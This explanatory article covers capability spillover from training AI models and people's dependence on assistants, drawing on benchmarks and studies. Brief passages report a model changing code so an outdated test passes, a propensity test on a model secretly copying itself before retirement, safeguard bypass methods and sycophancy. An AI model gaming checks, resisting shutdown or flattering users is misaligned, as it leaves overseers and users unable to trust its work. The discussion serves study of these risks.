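# Capability spillover and user dependence in AI assistants

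## What capability spillover and dependence mean

Capability spillover occurs when training an AI model on one kind of task also improves it at another kind that the training did not target. For example, training a model to write better programs might also improve it at tasks that have little to do with programming, or at tasks the developer would prefer it could not do. User dependence occurs when people come to need an AI assistant, for company or for getting things done, and are worse off without it. Both are by-products of building assistants that people find useful.

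Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example of spillover. When a user told it to, it could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

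In *Stack Underflow*, a summer 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, a software engineer with more than ten years' experience gives an example of dependence. The engineer had handed much of the daily work to an AI agent and then, half for fun, took a simple coding test. The engineer could easily explain the solution but struggled to write it and gave up. This is one person's account, and nobody measured how the engineer would have done on the test before using the agent.

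### How developers train and test a model

The model behind an assistant is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers adjust the weights by training the model in stages. This section's description of those stages follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts.

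In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a lot about chemistry, Java and contract law, but the developer has not yet adapted it to a particular use.

The shaping is called post-training. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. Another, reinforcement learning (RL), trains the model on its own attempts, which a person or a program scores, and makes the successful ones more likely. For code and mathematics, the score often comes from an automatic check, so RL can strengthen ways of working that no one wrote down as an example.

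Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, used both methods in turn. They wanted to improve the performance of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with public weights, on long office jobs involving documents, spreadsheets and calendars. At first it failed these so often that RL had almost no successes to reinforce, so they fine-tuned it on 3,000 recordings of another model doing such jobs, keeping only recordings that scored above 0.9 out of 1. Then they ran RL on 363 tasks, with eight attempts at each, and rewarded each attempt by the fraction of the task's requirements it met.

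Office jobs of this sort are long-horizon tasks, which have many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours or days. To do them, a model has to work as an agent, using tools such as a file browser or a command line, seeing the results, and continuing until the task is done, rather than producing one block of text. The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and control loop. A harness can be very simple. For the Mythos Preview tests, Carlini and colleagues put the program being tested on an isolated machine, started Anthropic's coding tool there, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw.

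What an agent can do depends on both the model and the harness. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots alone, while earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even when the harness supplied extra tools. Anyone comparing two models has to hold the harness fixed, or they can't tell which differences come from the models.

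Developers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, consists of problems in real software projects that an agent has to fix. The pass rate, also written pass@1, is the share of benchmark tasks a model solves on a single attempt. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten at each task would have an almost perfect score if it were allowed a hundred tries. For some dangers, allowing many tries is more realistic, since an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

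A general capability index combines many benchmark scores into one number. It is useful for ranking models, but it hides cases where a model does very well on hard tasks and badly on some easy ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many benchmarks are out of date or cover a narrow set of tasks, and some contain questions that were also in the training data. As a result, systems often do worse in real use than their scores suggest.

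### Measuring spillover

To put a number on spillover one needs two gains. One is the gain on tasks of the kind the training aimed at, measured on held-out tasks, which the developer kept out of training so that the model could not simply have memorised them. The other is the gain on a set of tasks of a different kind. The transfer ratio is the second divided by the first:

transfer ratio = gain on the untrained task set ÷ gain on held-out tasks of the trained kind

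In an invented example, a developer trains a model on bookkeeping, and its pass rate on held-out bookkeeping tasks rises 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. Its pass rate on legal research, which the training didn't cover, rises 5 points, from 30% to 35%. The transfer ratio is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A ratio of zero would mean no spillover, a ratio of 1 would mean legal research improved as much as bookkeeping, and a negative ratio would mean the bookkeeping training had made the model worse at legal research.

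In the office-work experiment, Ritchie and colleagues found that the pass rate on held-out office tasks rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. The pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training tasks included no software engineering. This gives a transfer ratio of 5.8 ÷ 17.5, or about 0.33. The ratio is imprecise because there were only 40 held-out office tasks, and the model went from solving 4 of them to solving 11. If it had solved 9, the ratio would have been 0.46, and if it had solved 13, it would have been 0.26. The ratio also depends on measuring gains in percentage points. Relative to their starting scores, the office tasks gained 175% and the software tasks 28%, which gives a ratio of only 0.16. A transfer ratio is best treated as a rough estimate and read alongside the scores it came from.

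The words "caused" and "aim" in the definition of spillover also need care. Showing that training caused a gain requires testing the same model before and after training, as the office-work experiment did, though with only one model and one training run. The public evidence on Mythos Preview compares it with a different, older model, so the explanation for its security skill depends on the developer's own judgement. The statement "we did not explicitly train it to do this" also does not rule out relevant material in the training set. Pretraining on a large part of the internet includes a lot of text about computer security. Later training may have taught the model to use that knowledge, which still counts as spillover under the definition but differs from learning a skill from nothing.

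### Ability, propensity and reach

A new model may alarm people because it can do something new, because it is more likely to do something it could already do, or because more people can now do something with its help. News reports and company announcements often don't distinguish these changes, though each calls for a different test and a different remedy.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines abilities and propensities. A model has an ability if, barring unfavourable conditions, it would usually succeed when it tried. Its propensities are what it tends to do. A model may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon and still refuse every time. A model can also tend to cover up its mistakes but be bad at it.

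*PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that offers models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found that a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, are largely independent of its general ability. A high score on a general capability index is therefore no evidence of good conduct. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, describes unsafe propensities that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with the model's intended use. This resembles spillover, but that term covers only abilities, and ability benchmarks will not detect a change in propensity.

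Propensity is also harder to test. A common method is to describe a situation to the model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model would behave. In their example, the model is told that its developer will retire it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working in a company would instead get a stream of lunch plans, policy documents and emails, with the relevant fact buried in one of them, and it would have tools to act with. The two researchers call their evidence preliminary, and whether such answers predict behavior remains an empirical question.

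Reach means who can use an ability, and a developer can change reach without changing the ability. The clearest example is again from Anthropic, which released one underlying model under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, in which separate AI systems detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Only a small group of vetted security and infrastructure organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic later suspended access to both and then restored it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers, government bodies and corporate partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models.

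Such safeguards limit access to a model's capabilities but don't fully prevent it. While testing Fable 5's safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute quickly made progress towards a general method of bypassing them, and Anthropic thinks such methods are probably impossible to rule out. Developers have even less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot recall the models.

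A capability's reach also depends on how much the user has to know. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working attack the next morning. People who already had access to the model but could not have used a half-finished attack could use that one.

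The importance of ability, propensity and reach in judging risk depends on the threat model, a stated path by which an AI system could cause serious harm. If criminals with little training use an assistant to break into a hospital's network, the harm requires ability and reach, but the only propensity it requires is a willingness to do as asked. If an agent copies itself off its developer's computers against instructions, the harm requires ability and propensity, but no outsider needs access to the model. Developers have mostly tied their promises to ability through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. A model can stay below every threshold while its tendencies worsen or its user base grows a hundredfold.

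### Emotional and practical dependence

Emotional dependence means needing an assistant for comfort or company. Its signs include distress or neglect of other relationships. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, had respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". Such answers depend on people noticing and admitting the feeling. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looked at conversations with AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. One participant felt sad about confiding in a machine "because it feels like I have no one else". It can be hard to tell from such a remark whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

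Heavy use alone is not dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, lists what does not count as dependence: exchanging a hundred messages on a complex task, calling the assistant a friend, preferring it to other help that remains available, and even having long emotional conversations while keeping up other support and coping with daily life. On this view, what matters is whether the person still functions without the assistant. This criterion is sensible, but a researcher who sees only the chat has to guess at much of the person's life outside it.

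Practical dependence means being unable or unwilling to do or check work without the assistant. The three parts of that definition do not always occur together in the evidence.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using an assistant leaves people less able to work without one. In one of its randomised trials, people worked through fraction problems. About half had an assistant in a sidebar, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. On those problems, this group solved 71%, against 77% for people who had never had the assistant. The gap is small, after a session of about 15 minutes, and falls far short of an inability to do the work, but random assignment makes the assistant the likely cause.

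Unwillingness to work without AI showed up by accident when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to time software developers with and without AI tools. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed were holding back tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which will have put some people off. Refusing to work the slow way is often sensible and does not mean that the person has forgotten how.

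A designer quoted in 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* said there was no way to check whether so much machine-written code was well written or secure. The obstacle in that case is the volume of code, which a designer who had lost no skill would also face.

An assistant's manner can increase both forms of dependence. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, makes an assistant pleasant to talk to. It also removes the disagreement that might have prompted users to recheck the work.

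### Why one account covers both

Spillover changes what an assistant can do, while dependence leads people to check less of its work. For example, an engineer may have stopped reading the code an agent writes when a new version arrives that, as a by-product of better programming, can also find and exploit weaknesses in the company's systems. The engineer would be the person best placed to notice if the agent did this unasked, but is no longer looking. Spillover also widens the range of work that people hand over, including work they never learned to do and so could not check.

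The studies above did not measure this link, which is so far only an argument. Ritchie and colleagues' experiment had no users, and Liu and colleagues gave every assisted participant the same model, so neither study can show whether people check less as a model's abilities spread.

Dependence could also become harmless as assistants grow more capable. The engineer in The New Atlantis takes this argument seriously, because programmers stopped needing assembly code, the machine's low-level instructions, once they had languages such as Python, and nobody misses the skill. But the engineer replies that an agent will sometimes introduce errors it cannot fix, and then somebody has to understand the underlying code. Whether dependence is harmless therefore depends on whether such failures become rare before there are too few people who can repair them.

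## What long tasks teach a model that other tasks reuse

Training on office tasks made a model better at fixing software, and Ritchie and colleagues think this is because both kinds of work require the same habits. Reconciling two spreadsheets and repairing a program take different knowledge, but both require an agent to work out what to do next, remember what it has found, keep to the original request and check the result. If long tasks train those habits, an assistant may improve at many kinds of work its developer never chose to train it on.

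### The goal loop

An agent works in a loop. It sets a goal, takes an action, observes the result, updates its picture of the situation and checks that picture against the goal. If the two match, it stops. Otherwise, it acts again. Opening a file counts as an action even though it changes nothing, because it adds to the picture. Ritchie and colleagues call this the goal loop and note that it resembles a model of human behaviour that the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram published in 1960.

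The loops in a long task are nested. Suppose a company asks an agent which of its software subscriptions to renew. The agent has to find the contracts, learn the budget and collect usage figures. Each of these is a goal with its own loop, and collecting usage figures splits again into finding each tool's dashboard and exporting a report. Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed one successful run of an office task and counted 53 loops, nested up to ten levels deep, in only 42 tool calls.

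They name four behaviours that hold such a structure together, and they illustrate each with mistakes that the model made before training.

- **Forming goals** means turning the larger request into the right next target. Asked how often clicks on a home page led to store views, the model divided clicks by views. It got conversion rates above 100%, remarked that this was strange and carried on.
- **Building state** means gathering the relevant facts and keeping them. The model threw away spreadsheet cells that contained formulas, treating them as non-numeric, although the report it was writing needed their calculated values.
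- **Keeping goals stable** means holding on to a requirement while solving some smaller problem.
- **Verifying** means finding evidence that the work is really done. The model extracted 44 books from a library catalogue and inspected its own list, but never checked whether the extraction had covered the whole catalogue.

Office and software mistakes can have the same cause, most clearly when the model fails to keep its goal stable. In an office task, the model had to plan a student's courses, all of them at second-year level. It wrote down the rule and correctly identified STAT1010 as a first-year course. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it picked STAT1010 as an elective and reported that every course met the rule. In a software task, it had to repair a parser, a program that reads structured text, so that the parser kept characters such as line breaks. It did this correctly, but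 then ran an old test that passed only if the parser removed a final line break. It changed the parser to pass the test, which undid the repair.

Both times, the model got the requirement right at first, then lost track of it while fixing a local problem. After training, it chose a valid second-year elective and moved another course to lighten the semester. It also left the parser unchanged because the old test checked for the old behaviour.

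### What changed after office training

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 problems, so the rise from 20.5% to 26.3% means about 42 more solved. The margin of error on this 5.8-point gain is roughly four points either way, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Nobody has repeated the training, so that margin doesn't include variation between training runs.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same trained model also did better on four other outside benchmarks. The largest gain, 9.6 points, was on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks that use many different tools. This result is also the least independent, because the training tasks reused some of Toolathlon's tool software and the team had looked at Toolathlon scores when choosing which model to train. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, was 2.8 points.

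The model's working habits on SWE-Bench Pro also changed. The share of runs in which it ran a standard software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It looked things up about as often as before, but the share of its reading that repeated material from earlier in the same run fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. Its average code change shrank from 416 added lines to 112. These figures are consistent with the account of the four behaviours, though smaller changes are not always better, and Ritchie and colleagues found no such measure for goal stability.

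The four behaviours come from an analysis of 103 tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, traced where each failed run went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the records. They did not study tasks that the model passed before training and failed afterwards, and there were probably quite a few. Of the 103 tasks, 77 were SWE-Bench Pro problems, so a net gain of about 42 would mean that the trained model failed about 35 problems it used to solve. The counts may come from slightly different runs, because the 103 include 12 office tasks and a score of 27.5% on 40 tasks is only 11. Perhaps the trained model also dropped requirements on those 35 problems. The four behaviours describe what the new successes had in common, but how often training produced them is unknown.

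### A reward for unfinished work

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) started from coding instead. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, with RL alone on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of these, the agent had to change a real software project, and in the other 700 it had to produce something at the command line. The agent never saw the checks that graded the requested work.

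The reward for changing a project had two parts:

reward = (1 if every test of existing behaviour passes, otherwise 0) × (requested checks passed ÷ requested checks in total)

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing scores 1 × 3/12, or 0.25. An attempt that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 tests of existing behaviour scores 0 × 12/12, or 0. The model therefore earns no reward for adding a feature if it breaks an old one. The command-line tasks had no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward was the fraction of checks passed.

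The partial credit in the second part matters because this kind of RL learns by comparing attempts. The model makes eight attempts at a task, and the algorithm scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

With an all-or-nothing reward, a group of eight attempts provides no training signal if all eight fail or all eight pass. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the chance that all eight pass is negligible. At a 5% chance of passing, 66% of groups provide no signal. Training on the hardest tasks therefore wastes the most computing, even though the model has the most to learn from them.

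With partial credit, the model can learn from most of these groups. Suppose no attempt finishes the task, but four attempts pass 3 of 12 checks and four pass 9. The rewards are 0.25 and 0.75, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the weaker attempts −1 and the better ones +1. An all-or-nothing reward would have given all eight zero. The office experiment had the same difficulty in a trial with four attempts per task, where the model fully solved only 16.8% of the tasks in at least one attempt.

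### Gains on six coding benchmarks

After one pass through the 1,700 tasks, the model improved on all six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain (points) | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
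| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

DeepSWE tests adding new features to existing projects, and SWE-Marathon tests building complete systems, which can take an agent hours. Three of the six intervals include zero, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon reflects an increase from one solved task to five. The combined evidence is stronger, with an average gain of 7.0 points and an interval from 3.0 to 11.0 across five sets. The researchers counted Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one set because the second is a revision of the first. They collected the training tasks before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 and SWE-Marathon came out, so those benchmarks cannot have leaked into the training tasks.

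The trained model also needed fewer steps. Its median run fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

Most of the untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. One task listed 20 requirements, including that two functions belong to a particular object. The model built almost everything correctly but defined the functions elsewhere, and 16 of 137 tests failed. After training, it passed all 137. On a SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a decompressor with no existing tool to check it against. It first wrote a compressor so that it could make test files and see whether they decompressed correctly. No training task involved compression. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge and learned from training how to finish work.

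### Other explanations for the gains

Ritchie and colleagues present the link between long tasks and the four behaviours as a hypothesis. They did not compare a model trained on deeply nested tasks with one trained on flat tasks, or office training with the same amount of software training. The coding study cannot replace these comparisons because it used a different and much stronger model. The two models made similar gains on SWE-Bench Pro, 5.8 and 4.7 points, but one started from 20.5% and the other from 60.1%.

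One rival explanation for the office result is that training directly rewarded effort. The reward included a floor for attempts that met fewer than half of a task's requirements. The floor rose by 0.05 for each tool call up to six, and by another 0.05 each for finishing normally and for using several different tools. An attempt that did all of this but met only one requirement in ten scored 0.40 instead of 0.10. Mehta and colleagues accept that the floor may account for some of the improvement in attempting and finishing tasks, but they did not repeat the training without it.

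Greater effort seems to explain at most part of the gain on software problems. The model made about 26 look-ups per SWE-Bench Pro problem before training and 24 after, so it had not been giving up early. But it ran tests twice as often after training, which is also a kind of effort, and it could presumably have done that before. If so, training changed what the model tends to do more than what it can do, and a better prompt or harness might have produced some of the same gain without the training.

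The training may also have been closer to software work than the term "office work" suggests. Mehta and colleagues say the tasks included terminals and bash, a command language, and agents use the same commands to repair software. In the first stage, the model also imitated recordings of Kimi K2.6, whose training presumably included plenty of code. The recordings showed only office tasks, but the habits in them could have come from programming. The experiment did not separate the effect of this stage from that of RL.

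All three papers come from Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so benefits from the finding that well-made data improves a model far beyond the data's subject. The company's summary compares the model to a junior engineer who spends a year planning weddings and comes back better at reviewing code. That comparison assumes a mechanism that the experiment left open. The researchers acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

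Other evidence supports the general idea, but less clearly the role of long tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions, a skill close to building state. After RL on command-line data alone, its prediction scores rose 14.2 points for the command line, 11.5 for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for calls to other tools. The transfer ratios for the last three are about 0.81, 0.83 and 0.35. These scores measure how well the model predicted outcomes, not how well it did the tasks.

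In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that skills transferred from much narrower exercises, such as finding the right function in a body of code. A model trained on these scored 25.4 points higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained small models on jobs of up to 14 tool calls and tested them on jobs of 16 to 28. The two larger models kept improving on the longer jobs, while the smallest declined late in training. Long tasks may be a good way to teach these habits, but they are evidently not the only way, and in other experiments trained skills did not transfer at all.

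### From coding to other work

The six benchmarks in the coding study are all technical, so they cannot show whether training on code makes a model better at non-technical tasks such as office work. The study also reported no held-out set of its own training tasks, so a transfer ratio cannot be calculated.

Existing coding agents offer some indirect evidence. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) built OpenHands-Versa by giving OpenHands, an agent for writing software, a browser that showed it screenshots, a search service and a way to read files such as PDFs and slides. OpenHands-Versa beat the best published agents with reproducible code on three benchmarks, scoring 34.4% against 25.3% on software problems that include images, 51.2% against 49.8% on GAIA's general research questions, and 33.1% against 24.0% on The Agent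 Company's simulated jobs in a software firm.

Some of that lead came from running on newer models than the rival agents used. The fairer comparison is between OpenHands and OpenHands-Versa on the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The new tools raised the GAIA score from 37.2% to 51.2% and The Agent Company score from 26.3% to 30.9%, and left the software score almost unchanged. Changing only the search service raised the score on GAIA's practice questions from 57.0% to 64.2%, a much bigger difference than the lead over the best specialist. Soni and colleagues trained nothing, so this is not spillover. They showed that a model that could already do general work needed only a few more tools to do it inside a coding agent.

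AI companies learned something similar from their customers. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) reports that developers used its coding agent, Claude Code, for programming and then for "almost everything else". Anthropic's own marketing and data staff also switched from the chat window to Claude Code for work with many steps. In January 2026 the company released Cowork, which has the same foundations as Claude Code but a simpler interface, and it later merged Cowork with ordinary chat.

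OpenAI did the same with its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June, about 20% of them knowledge workers rather than developers. In July the company built Codex technology into ChatGPT Work, an agent that makes documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long-awaited "super app" as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* described both companies' products as aimed at people who want what coding tools can do but lack the specialised knowledge to use them.

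In Cowork, people do far more office work than programming. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reported Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, in which business operations made up 33.4% and software development 8.7%. Programmers mostly use Claude Code instead, which lowers the software share. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells Cowork, and they measure what people delegate, not how well the agent does it. They also don't show that training on code produced the office skill, because developers train these models on many things at once. Products like Cowork have clearly widened access, since people who would never open a command line can now use an agent built for command-line users.

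### Whether long tasks measure anything extra

If long tasks train a distinct skill, long tests should reveal something that short ones miss. A low score on a long test isn't enough to show this, because more steps mean more chances to fail. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that makes a single repair correctly 80% of the time. If four repairs are independent, it should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), even if it has no special trouble with long work. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something else is going wrong.

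They propose to measure the gap with what they call the horizon residual:

horizon residual = log(expected success ÷ observed success)

Expected success is calculated by running the same agent on each stage separately, starting from a state in which the earlier stages are correct, and multiplying the success rates. In the example, the residual is log(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.4. A residual of zero would mean that the long task was no harder than the separate stages predicted. A positive residual does not show why the agent did worse than expected. The agent may have lost track of the goal, or its early mistakes may have spoiled files it needed later. The residual also depends on how the tester divides the task into stages.

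The best evidence that long tasks capture something isolated ones miss, at least in software, comes from ChainSWE, a benchmark of linked software bugs that Peng and colleagues discuss. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix when starting from correct code. However, nobody multiplied the separate scores to predict results for a whole chain, and Peng and colleagues found no published study that carries out the full comparison they recommend.

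Without that comparison, the office result could have a simpler explanation, which is that the model makes slightly fewer ordinary slips. Suppose each SWE-Bench Pro problem takes 50 equally hard steps and the agent must get every one right. A pass rate of 20.5% then corresponds to 96.9% reliability per step, and 26.3% to 97.4%, so an improvement of half a percentage point per step would produce the whole gain. Testing the stages separately before and after training would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the model had only become more reliable at each stage, expected and observed success would rise together and the residual would stay the same, whereas better goal-keeping over a long run should shrink it. Neither of Surge AI's experiments included that test.

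## What decides how far a trained skill travels

Training a model only on maths can make it better at coding or ruin its ability to follow simple instructions, depending on the training method. The subject of the training and the environment where an agent practises also matter. Most of the experiments used open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the models behind current assistants, so the results are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

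### Training on the model's own answers

An early experiment, *SWE-RL* (2025), used RL to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to reproduce changes programmers had made to public software. The reward, between 0 and 1, measured how closely the model's change matched the real one. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same starting model with supervised learning on similar repairs, mixed with general coding and dialogue. They then tested both models on five other kinds of task.

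| Task | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using code libraries (two tests) | 28.4, 29.1 | 25.7, 24.3 | 28.4, 29.1 |
| Working out a program's inputs or outputs (two tests) | 60.5, 61.9 | 68.4, 75.1 | 71.6, 75.5 |
| Maths, strict marking | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Maths, lenient marking | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
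| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The paper's abstract reports that RL improved performance on all five kinds of task, but the library scores did not change. Most of the maths gain came from how the model presented its answers. Under strict marking, only one format counted as correct, and when the researchers accepted a second common format, the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score across the five kinds of task by 1.3 points with strict maths marking, but raised it by 0.7 with lenient marking. With either marking, RL did no harm on any of the tests, while supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at writing functions and using libraries.

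Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a much larger difference. They first tested more than 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning, and most of those that did well at maths had not improved elsewhere. These models differed in many ways, so the team also trained a single model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems by two methods. One was RL, which rewarded correct answers, and the other was supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions.

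RL raised the average maths score from 27.7 to 53.8, and the better of two supervised fine-tuning versions raised it to 49.8. On a coding test, RL raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6, but the same supervised version lowered it to 21.9. On a test of following instructions, the score stayed at about 70 after RL and fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after supervised fine-tuning.

The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* narrows the explanation to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it has produced itself. According to its abstract, on-policy training transfers whether it uses RL or supervised learning. A plausible reason is that a model's own text is already likely under its current weights, so training needs only small adjustments. Training on another model's text pushes it towards wording it would rarely produce, and the larger adjustments may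 disturb weights that other tasks rely on.

Measurements of the model's internal activity partly support this. On maths questions, the activity shifted by 8.5 units on average after RL and by about 20 after supervised fine-tuning. On tasks that need little reasoning, though, the shifts were similar, at 36.9 after RL and 38.2 after the better supervised version, so their size cannot explain why the average score was 53.2 after RL and only 21.1 after the supervised version.

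*Ask to Distill* (2026) reports transfer between skills without ordinary RL. In on-policy distillation, a small model writes answers and learns from how a stronger model would have continued them. Training on maths questions improved coding, and training on coding questions improved maths, although the experiments did not isolate why. Imitating another model does not always prevent transfer, since the office-work experiment began with imitation before moving to RL.

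### Subjects the model already half knows

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran RL on one subject at a time and tested the model on all six subjects in their training set, GURU. The subjects were maths, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which mostly means predicting what a program will do without running it. They used 3,000 examples of each.

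Maths, code and science improved even when the training covered a different subject, but logic, simulation and tables improved little without training examples of their own. MBZUAI's *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an account from the university where much of the team works, reports, for example, that logic training did not help with tables and simulation training did not help with logic.

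Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining. Pretraining data includes a lot of maths, code and science, so RL on almost anything can draw out what models have already learned. It includes far fewer logic grids, so models have to learn that skill during RL.

The team tested this by allowing many attempts per problem. On a maths contest, their trained 7-billion-parameter model clearly beat its untrained version with few attempts, but the untrained version caught up at 64. Training had mostly made correct answers more frequent. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the trained model found solutions that the untrained one did not find even with many attempts. The result also depends on model size, because the untrained 32-billion-parameter model never caught up on the maths contest.

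The six subjects are less separate than their labels suggest. *SWE-RL* gained 11.1 points from training on software repairs on one of the simulation tests, in which a model must find a program's input given its output. On the same test, in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on maths scored 69.4, while their model, trained on all six subjects, scored 61.7.

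Within a subject, the difficulty of the training problems also matters. When the team trained on mostly hard maths problems instead of a full range, scores on a hard maths contest rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but the score on an easy coding test fell from 82.3 to 73.1. Other scores outside maths rose or fell by at most 3.5 points, which could be chance on tests of at most 200 questions. Training on an equal mixture of all six subjects worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better, though the mixture had six times as many examples.

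### Changed interfaces

An agent also has to handle unfamiliar observations and actions. Xi, Guo and colleagues (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026) trained agents in one of five small text worlds and tested them in the other four. The worlds were an online shop (WebShop), a trivia quiz with a search engine (SearchQA), a household (ALFWorld), a grid of rooms (BabyAI) and a crafting game (TextCraft).

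Their 7-billion-parameter model gained 41.5 points on average in the world where it trained and 3.4 in the others, a transfer ratio of about 0.08. A 3-billion-parameter model had a ratio of about 0.07. Individual pairs varied enormously:

| Trained in | Tested in | Gain in the trained world | Gain in the other world | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | WebShop | 14.9 | 18.5 | 1.24 |
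| WebShop | SearchQA | 57.9 | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| BabyAI | WebShop | 21.8 | −18.3 | −0.84 |

The first two rows show that transfer can run mostly one way. The untrained agent pasted the whole request into the search box. Trivia training taught it to search for the key details instead, which also helps with shopping. Shopping practice evidently taught it little that helped with trivia.

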